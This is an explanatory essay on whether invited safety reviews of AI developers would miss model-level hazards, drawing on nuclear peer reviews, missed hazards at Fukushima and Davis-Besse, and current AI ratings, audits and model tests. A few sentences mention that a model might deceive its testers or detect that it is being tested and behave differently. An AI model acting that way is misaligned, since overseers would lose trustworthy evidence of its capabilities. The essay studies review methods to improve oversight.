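# Would invited safety reviews of AI developers miss hazards in the models themselves?

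## What is an invited safety review, and what does it examine?

An invited safety review is an examination by outsiders, requested by the organisation under review or its government. The organisation that lets the reviewers in is called the host. Nuclear power plants have hosted such reviews since 1983, and some of the reviews came before accidents whose causes the reviewers had not examined. Companies that develop AI models have begun to host outside reviewers too. Whether those reviewers would miss dangers in the same way depends a good deal on what a review examines. The nuclear programmes have published enough about their methods to show in detail what their reviews cover.

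Two international bodies run the main nuclear review programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, sends out Operational Safety Review Teams, or OSARTs. It created this programme in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and by 2022 had carried out 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries, according to its brochure from that year, *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members are the companies that run the plants, was formed in response to the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and began its own reviews in 1991.

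### One mission from start to finish

EDF Energy, the British arm of the French utility EDF, operates Heysham 2, a nuclear power station in north-west England. An IAEA team visited the station from 2 to 19 October 2023 on the 220th OSART mission, and the IAEA published the results in its *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2023).

The British government invited the IAEA to review Heysham 2, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *OSART report on Heysham 2 nuclear power plant, 2023* (2024). A government normally writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months before a mission. About a year before the mission, the team leader visits the plant for a few days and settles the exact scope with its management. The plant, its parent utility or the national regulator agrees to pay.

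At least a month before the team arrives, the plant sends it an advance information package. This covers the plant's organisation, current practices, safety indicators and general design, and may include the results of a self-assessment. The plant also names a counterpart for each area under review, often a senior manager. In addition, it names a "host plant peer", an experienced employee who attends the team's meetings and finds the right person when something needs clarifying.

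The Heysham 2 team had 13 members. Three were IAEA staff, and the others came from utilities and consultancies in eight countries. Between them they had 354 years of nuclear experience. IAEA rules keep nationals of the host country off the team, but the rule concerns nationality and not employer: two of the reviewers worked for EDF in France, and one of those two covered leadership and management. (Nothing in the findings suggests that this softened them. The passages on leadership are among the bluntest in the report.)

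The team reviewed ten areas:

- leadership and management for safety
- training and qualification
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support, which takes in plant modifications and ageing equipment
- operating experience feedback, meaning how the plant learns from past events
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness and response
- accident management, meaning what staff would do in a severe accident

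On site, reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. The IAEA says they spend more than half their time in the field. The team pools its observations every day and gradually groups similar facts into "issues", each based on particular paragraphs of the IAEA's safety standards. Their counterparts at the plant check the observations for accuracy throughout the review, so plant staff have heard nearly everything by the exit meeting on the last day.

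At Heysham 2, the team raised 19 issues. Eight were recommendations, which address practices that fall short of an IAEA standard, and 11 were suggestions, which are ideas for improvement that don't directly involve a standard. The team also listed nine good practices for other plants to copy.

Reviewers found oil leaks on all the diesel generators, which supply emergency power. They also saw many leaks and worn parts that the plant's own staff had not identified, mostly in places that staff walked through all the time. Six days before the mission began, one diesel generator had leaked oil during a test run, and some of the oil had briefly caught fire. The plant had a backlog of 2,455 lower-level defects. Staff had first recorded one leak in June 2020, cancelled the repair two years later because the leak did not show up in a test, and then rescheduled the repair for 2024 after the leak came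 back. Outsiders are good at noticing such defects because they have not had years to get used to them.

The plant and the regulator may comment on the draft before the IAEA finalises it. Circulation then stays restricted for 90 days, or longer if the host country asks. Britain published the Heysham 2 report in April 2024.

A smaller team normally returns after about 18 months to grade the plant's response, but at Heysham 2 it returned after 27 months. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2026) covers that second visit, in January 2026. The team judged six issues resolved and twelve to be making satisfactory progress. Severe oil leaks had fallen from nine to zero in 18 months, though the total number of leaks had only fallen from 170 to 134. The team found insufficient progress on one issue, the management of ageing equipment. The plant had reviewed its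 own programme and found it adequate, but had not documented any comparison with the IAEA standard.

It is typical for 18 out of 19 issues to be resolved or progressing satisfactorily. Across the 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, the IAEA gave those grades to over 97% of findings. This is good evidence that hosts act on what they hear, although "satisfactory progress" is a lenient grade. Heysham 2 received it for maintenance even though botched jobs had kept needing rework for the previous two years. The figure also covers only the issues that the first team recorded, so a mission that overlooked the most dangerous hazard on the site could still score 100%.

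### What the IAEA does not claim

In the foreword to the Heysham 2 report, the IAEA's Director General explains that an OSART mission is not a regulatory inspection and does not replace an exhaustive assessment of a plant's overall safety, which the regulator normally requires of the operator. The mission does not try to evaluate overall safety or rank plants against each other. It is a "snapshot in time", and readers should take care with its conclusions at any later date. Whether the operator acts on the advice is "entirely discretionary".

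Reviewers start from the expectation that the plant already meets its own country's safety requirements. They therefore assess how well people run the plant, not whether it is safe as designed and licensed.

The IAEA leaves a topic out of the report when reviewers had nothing to add on it. A topic's absence therefore means only that the team reached no further conclusion about it, not that the team found no problems.

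Readers do not always keep to these limits. When the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published the report, it told the public that the experts had observed that safety performance at Heysham 2 "was good". The report's main conclusions contain no overall grade, only an acknowledgement of the managers' commitment to improving safety, a list of some good practices and proposals for improvement. EDF published the station director's description of the review as "a thorough assessment of operational safety". That is closer to the IAEA's own language, since the agency does offer an independent view of operational safety, but a member of the public could hardly be expected to notice how much the word "operational" limits the review's scope.

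### How WANO's reviews differ

In WANO's peer reviews, a visiting team similarly reads documents, conducts interviews and spends a lot of time observing. The differences are in who conducts the review, who requests it and who can read the result.

The reviewers come from other operators and compare the plant with WANO's "standards of excellence", which demand more than compliance. WANO members must host reviews. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for new reactors, contrasts this duty with the IAEA's missions, which happen when a state asks. For a new unit, the utility's chief executive still writes to WANO to request the review, so the process begins with a kind of invitation. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO gives an operating plant a numerical rating after its review, intended for the chief executive. The IAEA does not rank plants.

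WANO does not publish its findings. Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, defended this in a 2017 interview with World Nuclear News, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He argued that reviewers can be far more forthright if the plant knows their words will stay private, and that staff who feared publicity would stop volunteering their weaknesses. WANO signs a confidentiality agreement with every member, and an outsider with a legitimate reason to see a review must sign one too. WANO's governors debated publication at length after the 2011 Fukushima accident and decided against it.

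That is still the practice. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO works under "strict confidentiality" and has completed more than 1,000 reviews. Dalton (2026), in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*, reports that the visits continue every four years and that WANO now also collects quarterly data on around 60 performance indicators from more than 400 reactors.

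Prozesky's argument has independent, though old, support. In *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), who studied the process with WANO's cooperation, thought that the prospect of publication often made IAEA reports "quite diplomatic" and that confidentiality allowed a more open review. They also noted that WANO treats the plant manager as the customer, and that its team leaders tone down blunt statements too. Confidentiality therefore probably makes reviews somewhat franker, but not as frank as one might hope.

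WANO's reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. In its self-assessment for the 2026 IAEA follow-up, the Heysham 2 nuclear plant cited WANO's closing of its findings on ageing management as validation of its improvements. The IAEA team then gave ageing management the only failing grade of the follow-up. Both verdicts may be right, because the two bodies use different criteria, but an outside reader cannot tell without seeing WANO's review.

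### Sound procedures on a false premise

Both programmes are mostly process audits, which here means that they check whether an organisation has sound procedures, roles and habits and follows them. The IAEA's *Types of OSART missions* describes the focus at operating plants as the performance of management processes and staff. An OSART review also goes well beyond paperwork, as the oil leaks show. The IAEA would not use the word "audit", and says that an OSART review is neither an inspection nor an audit against national codes.

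A process audit can be done perfectly and still miss a hazard. Suppose a restaurant kitchen guards against nut allergies with separate boards and pans, a log of every order, and spot checks by the manager. An inspector spends a week there and finds nothing wrong. But a supplier has changed the recipe of a sauce, and the jar labeled "nut-free" now contains peanut. The cooks follow the procedure and still serve peanut to a customer who asked for none, because someone would have to test the sauce to discover the problem.

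In a nuclear plant, the label on the jar corresponds to the design basis, the set of events, such as the highest expected tsunami, that engineers build the plant to withstand. A review can address a related problem without examining the design basis itself. At Heysham 2, reviewers saw loose objects in areas where the plant has special rules against earthquake damage, and they suggested applying those rules more strictly. By 2026 the plant had done so, and the follow-up team marked the issue as resolved. None of the 19 issues concerns how strong an earthquake the plant should expect.

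Reviewers do sometimes correct a premise. The Heysham 2 team told the plant to change an emergency radiation dose limit to 50 millisieverts, because the existing controls departed from the IAEA standard. They could do that because the correct limit had already been established. Where no standard exists, reviewers rely on experience. In their 2003 study, Wahlström and colleagues found that WANO's reviewers typically work without an explicit model of what makes a plant safe. They use tacit models instead, based largely on incidents at their own plants, which help them recognise problems the industry has seen before but are much less useful for new ones.

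An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a design basis is a capability assumption, a belief about what a model can or cannot do that the developer's safeguards or safety case depend on. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For instance, a developer might believe that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and therefore release it with light safeguards. If the belief is wrong, staff can follow every release procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model.

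A model-level hazard is a danger that comes from what an AI model can do or tends to do, however good the procedures around it are. Tendencies matter as much as capabilities, since a model that deceives the people testing it is hazardous even if it knows nothing about weapons.

An invited review of an AI developer could miss a hazard in the model itself in three ways. First, the developer may hold a wrong assumption about the model's capabilities, and reviewers who arrive with the kind of expectation that OSART teams bring may never test it. Second, the hazard may be one that nobody in the industry has recognised, so no standard mentions it and no reviewer has seen it at another company. Third, someone at the company may have evidence of the hazard, but the host chooses which documents, people and systems the reviewers see, and its selection may not include that evidence.

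## What did nuclear peer reviews miss before accidents?

Four nuclear events bear on whether peer reviews overlook serious hazards: the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, an accidental chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, and the discovery of a badly corroded reactor at Davis-Besse in 2002. Fukushima and Davis-Besse are good evidence that a plant can go through several reviews with a serious hazard in place. The other two are weaker evidence because the Tokaimura plant was outside the main review programmes and the operator's list of reviews at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa gives no dates.

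### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-east Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water disabled the emergency power supply and cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's design basis assumed a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres. The tsunami that struck reached 14 to 15 metres, and the ground around four of the six reactors stood at 10 metres, according to Japanese government figures that the American Nuclear Society reprinted.

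TEPCO's March 2013 account of the accident lists the outside reviews its plants had received beforehand. WANO and the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), a domestic industry body, had each reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice. WANO had also reviewed TEPCO's head office once. The IAEA had never sent a review mission to Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO does not date any of these reviews, but JANTI was only founded in 2005, so its reviews were probably fairly recent, unless TEPCO also counted those of the body that JANTI absorbed.

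The reviewers' findings were mainly about operations, maintenance and radiation control. Nothing suggests that any of them questioned the 5.7-metre tsunami height, though WANO's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule it out. TEPCO's internal auditors did not re-examine the design either.

Many people had reason to doubt the figure. According to *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016), the original design basis, from 1966, was about 3 metres, and TEPCO raised it to 5.7 metres using a method that Japan's civil engineering society issued in 2002. In July 2002, a government research body concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one.

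After the accident, the government's investigation committee asked seismologists what they had believed at the time. Its chapter *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* reports that some had accepted the 2002 conclusion, while others thought such earthquakes were confined to particular stretches of the trench. They generally believed that a magnitude 9 earthquake would not happen there. A government disaster-planning panel left the Fukushima scenario out of its plans because no such event had been recorded. TEPCO estimated the chance of a tsunami above the design basis at about one in 10,000 per year and decided that the risk was not high.

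In 2008, TEPCO calculated that an earthquake of the disputed kind would cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company then commissioned more studies and set up an expert panel. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) recounts how criminal investigations and trials later revealed that TEPCO's management had put off tsunami measures.

TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres was very close to the tsunami's real height, but partly by luck. It came from modelling an earthquake near the trench, a hazard that TEPCO and some seismologists knew about. Some researchers now think that the 2011 disaster combined that kind of earthquake with a different type closer to the coast, and no one in the field had envisaged both at once.

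Japan's nuclear regulator also missed the tsunami hazard. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, found that the regulator had failed to review TEPCO's tsunami simulations. It also argued that TEPCO could have learned from a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, after which European countries greatly strengthened their plants against extreme external events. TEPCO had its own warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded part of Fukushima Daiichi and stopped an emergency diesel generator.

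Within three months of the accident, an IAEA team concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011). The team had hindsight and, unlike an ordinary peer review team, was assigned to investigate the disaster.

Some of the failures were in staff preparation rather than design. TEPCO's own root-cause analysis concluded that its staff did not believe a severe accident could happen and so had not prepared for one. Training had become a formality. On the day of the accident, most senior managers in the emergency centre guessed that one reactor's backup cooling system was still running without power, and many did not understand how the system worked. Peer reviewers are well placed to notice such weaknesses, but WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and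 paid less attention to limiting their consequences, as its managing director acknowledged in a lecture, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012).

Better training might not have saved Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, came through the same disaster without a meltdown. Daini had hosted an IAEA mission and Daiichi had not, but Daini also faced a tsunami only about half as high and kept one external power line. TEPCO judged that swapping the two workforces would probably have changed nothing.

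### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007

In July 2007, an earthquake shook another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on Japan's west coast, harder than its design values allowed for. TEPCO lists one IAEA mission and two WANO reviews there before March 2011, but the list does not show which of them came before the earthquake or who, if anyone, had suspected that the design values were too low.

If some of the reviews did come first, they probably missed the hazard for the same reason as at Fukushima. The strength of the earthquake that a plant must withstand is part of its licensed design, which these reviews don't cover. That limit remained after both events. An IAEA team that visited two of the plant's reactors in 2015 reviewed ten areas of operation, including severe accident management, but not the strength of future earthquakes.

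This case alone is little evidence about reviews. It matters more as a warning to TEPCO, at one of its own plants less than four years before Fukushima, that natural events could exceed a plant's design basis. In a lecture, Felgate lists it among earlier external events, along with the Blayais flood and the 2004 tsunami at Madras in India, and complains that the industry had not made full use of such experience.

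### Tokaimura, 1999

JCO workers at a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura used an illegal shortcut to save time when handling a uranium solution, and set off a chain reaction. Two employees died, and the authorities advised nearby residents to evacuate temporarily. TEPCO's summary of the accident suggests that the causes included poor training and poor understanding of criticality (the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself).

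The main peer review programmes did not cover the fuel plant at Tokaimura. The IAEA's OSART missions go to power plants, and WANO is an association of operators. WANO's membership still did not include fuel suppliers in 2013, when the trade journalist Will Dalrymple interviewed its leaders. Japan's own peer reviews began partly because of the Tokaimura accident. In response to it, 36 companies formed a network to carry out the reviews, which JANTI later took over.

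People at the plant knew about the shortcut, though apparently not how dangerous it was. An ordinary process audit might well have caught it, since auditors compare what workers do with the approved procedure. We can therefore learn something from the accident about which sites get reviews, but almost nothing about how good the reviews are.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, has boric acid in its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, like other plants of its type. If the water leaks, the acid can eat through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. Beside it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to contain the pressurised coolant, was holding it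 back.

Nobody was hurt, but the US Congress's audit office called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

A task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated the agency's own failings as well as the plant's. According to its report, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, both the regulator and the industry had recognised the danger about ten years earlier. Inspectors had seen cracked nozzles in France in 1991. In 1993, the American industry considered whether leaks from such cracks could corrode a reactor's lid. It concluded that routine inspections would find a leak well before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. Many of the NRC's staff did not know of tests in which boric acid solution corroded steel at up to about four inches per year.

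At the plant, staff assumed that acid on the hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. They had many signs that something was wrong:

- Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers inside the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and early 2002.
- From 1999, reddish-brown material built up on the filters of the radiation monitors. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak.
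- In 2000, a video inspection of the lid astonished some of the people carrying it out, who talked of "mountains" of deposits.
- Managers deferred a plan to cut larger access holes for inspecting and cleaning the lid at least 11 times.

The main outside reviewer in the United States is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. Its reports are private, so there is no public list of its visits to Davis-Besse. In a memo, the NRC (1994) compared an INPO evaluation of the plant with its own view and found the two essentially the same, so INPO had visited at least once by then. Teaching material on MIT OpenCourseWare puts Davis-Besse in INPO's category 1 before the discovery, which would be its top grade, but this evidence is second-hand.

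The NRC task force found that some third-party reviewers had noted the plant's long history of leaks and an earlier case in which boric acid had dissolved the fasteners on a valve, but had not connected these signs. The plant's internal auditors praised engineers for cleaning the lid thoroughly, but they based this on paperwork and did not look at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

The regulator overlooked the same problem. At a later hearing, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives complained that NRC inspectors had given Davis-Besse "green" findings, meaning that it fully met its performance objectives. One NRC inspector learned of the deposits in 2000 but didn't follow up or tell his supervisor.

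In June 2003, George Felgate of INPO, who later ran WANO, told an NRC advisory committee that INPO had let a member down. He said it was improving its data analysis and would look harder at leadership and organisation instead of at separate departments. A committee member asked what evidence showed that INPO, having failed like everyone else, could correct itself. Felgate conceded that INPO would have to prove itself.

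### Which kind of failure was it?

The four cases do not sort neatly into types of failure, but this is roughly how they look.

| Case | Best explanation for the miss | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | Wrong premise: the tsunami height | TEPCO had itself calculated 15.7 metres |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Wrong premise: the earthquake strength | The reviews may have come after the earthquake |
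| Tokaimura | Facility not covered | A normal process audit might have found the problem |
| Davis-Besse | Poor inspection, helped by a wrong premise about corrosion | The evidence was on site and several people had seen it |

Davis-Besse is the accident that least fits the idea that reviews fail because they leave out design. Staff would have prevented the damage to the lid if they had cleaned it, inspected it and repaired the leak, and an operational review covers all of these tasks. Nuclear Engineering International reported the owner's finding that staff had relied on their belief that a nozzle leak was improbable. The NRC replied that their attitude had really been that it "can't happen". The premise was false, but anyone who inspected the lid properly could have corrected it. The symptoms were already visible to reviewers, so a wider scope would not have helped.

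None of the four is a clear example of a hazard that nobody had recognised. Fukushima comes closest, because seismologists had not imagined that particular combination of earthquakes. The Committee on Prevention of Severe Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants, a group of Japanese nuclear experts, describes the tsunami in *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents* (2021) as an event that no one had anticipated. That is hard to reconcile with the 2002 warning and the 2008 calculation. A peer reviewer could not have settled the argument among the seismologists, but could have asked how the plant would cope if the pessimists were right.

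There is also no proof that anyone hid the decisive evidence from a reviewer. Whether WANO's or JANTI's teams could have seen the 15.7-metre result is not public, and some of their visits may have come before it existed. But nuclear operators have concealed things from others. In 2002, TEPCO admitted to cover-ups involving its inspection records, and in 2006 it announced that staff had falsified seawater temperatures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. According to Felgate's lecture, a reactor at Kori in South Korea lost all AC power for 12 minutes in February 2012, and the station manager kept this from the regulator and his own head office. A review team arriving the following week would have depended on that manager for access.

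### The case for the reviewers

The reviewers do not deserve all the blame for this, because setting and checking the design basis is a regulator's job. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* that US regulations determine which events a plant must withstand. After Fukushima, they recommended that the NRC make operators re-evaluate their protection against earthquakes and floods. They did not propose leaving this to peer reviewers, and they thought voluntary industry initiatives should not substitute for regulation.

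A visiting team of plant managers and engineers has no special knowledge of seismology and could not acquire it in two or three weeks on site. The team does know how people operate reactors. By Felgate's count, human error caused 16 of the 23 events that had damaged a reactor core. If so, a programme that concentrates on human performance addresses the most common cause of core damage.

Reviews may also have prevented accidents. If reviewers notice a leaking generator, the plant repairs it, and the generator starts when it is needed ten years later, nobody will record that a review prevented an accident. WANO had completed about 500 reviews by 2013, and it would be surprising if none had prevented a serious accident.

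This defence is only partly convincing. It relies on the regulator doing its part, and in Japan the regulator had not reviewed TEPCO's simulations. Reviewers didn't need to be seismologists to ask when the company had last re-estimated the tsunami hazard and what it found. The defence fails almost completely at Davis-Besse, where the problem was maintenance and inspection.

### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

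A miss rate would be the share of serious hazards at reviewed plants that reviewers failed to find. Calculating it would require knowing the total number of such hazards, including those reviewers caught and those they missed that never did any harm. The four cases supply neither number, since we know of them only because something went wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 reviewed plants each had one serious hidden hazard. Reviewers might have found 48 of them and missed the two that led to Fukushima and Davis-Besse, a miss rate of 4%. Or they might have found none, a miss rate of 100%, and the other 48 plants were lucky. The list of accidents would be the same in both cases.

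Luck of this kind is common when the hazard is a rare natural event. Take TEPCO's estimate that a tsunami above the design basis had a one in 10,000 chance of arriving each year. A plant with that weakness would have about a 0.4% chance of such a tsunami over 40 years. Roughly 250 plants could share the weakness before one would expect to see a single flood, and the reviewers who missed it at the others would never hear about it. (TEPCO's estimate was probably too low, but the point survives a much higher one.)

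Dividing the number of accidents by WANO's 500 reviews does not help either, because the result depends heavily on how often tsunamis strike and how well regulators do their work. Tokaimura also shouldn't count, since nobody from these programmes had reviewed it.

The cases show that peer reviews can miss hazards, and in some detail how this happens. Four teams visited Fukushima Daiichi and a fifth visited the head office while the plant's design basis contained the wrong tsunami height. To learn how often reviewers miss hazards, someone would have to hide known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

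### What WANO changed after 2011

WANO set up a commission the month after the accident. Nearly all of its 14 members were current or former executives of nuclear operators or WANO. WANO's members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations in October 2011, and WANO turned them into 12 projects, four of which are especially relevant here.

In the first change, WANO's reviewers began to examine emergency preparedness in April 2013, and WANO also added severe accident management and the on-site storage of spent fuel. This change addresses the lack of training and preparation that TEPCO described, and is probably the most useful one.

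WANO also shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four, with a follow-up visit halfway through. That should help reviewers catch problems that grow between visits, such as leaks, but it doesn't make them more likely to question a premise that every team takes for granted.

WANO now requires a corporate review every six years to examine how decisions at head office affect safety at the plants. This makes sense after Fukushima, where senior management made the important choices about the tsunami. But TEPCO's head office had already had a corporate review before the accident. That is not encouraging, though the review may have taken place before the 2008 calculation, so it does not prove that such reviews are useless.

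Design was the most difficult area. In 2012, Felgate spoke only of adding "some aspects of design". Dalrymple said in 2013 that the project aimed to examine the robustness of the plants' design basis, and that it was "proving tricky". In its annual review, WANO (2015) explained that reviewers would take design information into account and check that plants properly managed the features on which safety depends, but would not evaluate the design itself. Nuclear Plant Journal repeated this limit in 2018 and added that WANO does not recommend design changes.

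Under these rules, a reviewer at Fukushima Daiichi could check that staff maintained the sea wall, but it is much less clear that the reviewer could conclude the wall was too low. The European stress tests, in contrast, re-examined plants' margins against earthquakes and floods. The IAEA has also pointed out that some of its own peer reviews cover the design of sites against specific hazards. These reviews are separate from OSART missions, so a country can invite one without the other.

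There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. In *Enhancing Nuclear Safety and Reliability*, WANO's chief executive, Prozesky (2018), wrote that WANO's members had made about 6,000 safety enhancements in response to Fukushima and that safety margins had improved. These are WANO's own claims, and the number of enhancements doesn't show how much they reduced risk. Regulators also ordered many upgrades in the same years, so it is difficult to tell what WANO's reviews added.

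WANO began internal assessments of its own offices in 2012. When Dalrymple asked for the results, its chairman declined to share them. There has been no accident on the scale of Fukushima since, but such accidents were already so rare that a decade or so without one proves very little.

### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it breaks

The comparison is strongest for assumptions that reviewers take as given. Reviewers who checked only whether an AI developer's staff had followed its release policy would not test the developer's assumptions about what its models can do, much as the review teams at Fukushima Daiichi apparently did not test the plant's estimate of a 5.7-metre maximum tsunami height.

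At Davis-Besse, the plant's staff, the industry and the regulator all thought that a nozzle leak would be found before it did much harm. Another reviewer who shared that belief would have added very little safety. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason. AI reviewers who learned the work at the same few companies, or who rely on the same tests, would be vulnerable to it too.

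AI reviews differ substantially from nuclear ones, though, and most of the differences make the AI reviewer's task harder. Reactor physics is settled, so engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave from its design, but nobody can reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do from how it was built. Nuclear designs also change slowly. The first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi began operating in 1971 and was still in use 40 years later, so a review team that returned after four or six years found largely the same machine. An AI developer may replace its main model several times between two such visits, and a finding about the old model may no longer apply.

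Leaving design to the regulator is also harder to defend for AI. Nuclear regulators have licensed plant designs for decades, but no equally established authority approves an AI developer's beliefs about its models. If invited reviewers don't check those beliefs, it may be nobody else's job to do so.

AI reviewers have one advantage over nuclear reviewers: they can test the model for hazards if the company gives them access, whereas a nuclear team cannot test a plant against a real 15-metre tsunami. But the results may mislead, because a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

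The premise that failed at Fukushima came from seismology, a less settled part of nuclear safety. Experts disagreed, the historical record was short, and the worst case turned out to be outside the prevailing theory. Reviewers of AI developers face that kind of uncertainty about the models themselves.

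## Who reviews AI developers today, and what do the reviews cover?

Outsiders review AI developers in at least six ways, and these reviews differ from one another much more than OSART missions and WANO peer reviews do. They range from ratings of a company's published policies, done without using its models, to government tests of what a model can do before its public release. Like OSART missions, the ratings and management audits are poor at catching wrong premises. The model tests do examine the models themselves, although most testers get little access.

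### Ratings of published policies

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

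The 65 criteria are adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They carry different weights and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The raters published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, along with the passages they relied on and their reasoning.

The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 51%, so most of these companies could have done far better by adopting practices already in use. The raters concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

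Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Seven companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A high score would show that a company had put definite commitments in writing. This helps auditors, who can hardly check a company against a promise to act "as appropriate", a phrase Stelling and colleagues found attached to some of the most important decisions. The raters scored only whether a commitment was present, so a high score would not show that the commitments are any good or that the company keeps them. The raters warn that practice may differ from what is on paper.

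It would show even less about the models. A company that promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, sets a clear threshold, and gives a named executive the power to stop the release would score well on all three, even if the test is too weak to reveal what the model can do.

### Ratings that add a company survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, to assess nine companies on 37 indicators. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Five of the nine answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). Seven outside experts then graded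 the companies in the areas they knew best.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

In the survey, companies disclose facts they have not published elsewhere, but they write the answers themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch a developer that is wrong about its own model, because the developer can honestly report a false belief.

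The index covers some model behavior as well as company process. Its section on current harms includes results from public benchmarks, which measure things such as how well a model resists harmful requests. The section on risk assessment grades how thoroughly companies test for dangerous capabilities, including their elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test), but the panel does not repeat the tests. Some indicators are unrelated to hazards in current models, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

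A good grade in the index doesn't mean that a company's models are harmless. The index's introduction describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic therefore had both the best grade and one of the most hazardous models of early 2026. The panel graded how responsibly each company behaved, and a company can behave fairly responsibly with a very dangerous model.

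### Certificates and reviews of risk reports

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can review a company without an invitation, but certification requires one because the company hires the auditor. ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Auditors look for suitable policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records, and for evidence that staff use them. This is almost purely a process audit, and the certificate covers the management system rather than any particular model.

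A company can also write its own report on the risks of a model and ask outsiders to criticise it. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do autonomously, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions both as promising early examples.

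Such a review is harder to classify. The reviewers examine an argument about a model, so they can directly question an assumption about what the model can do, whereas an OSART team does not question a plant's design in this way. But much of the evidence in the argument comes from the company's own tests. Unless the reviewers run some tests themselves, they are better able to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence than whether the evidence is right.

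### Tests of the models

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if the developer agrees. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed this since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026. The institute cited the arrangement as a reason not to pass new laws. Britain's AI Security Institute has run similar pilots.

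Private organisations test models too. METR lists 15 reports on its own model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, the latest on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developers cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not involved in the evaluations. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to and free use of their models.

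In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed the safety of each other's models. This resembles a WANO peer review and probably carries the same risk that the reviewers share the reviewed company's mistaken beliefs, but these reviewers could run their own tests on the other company's models.

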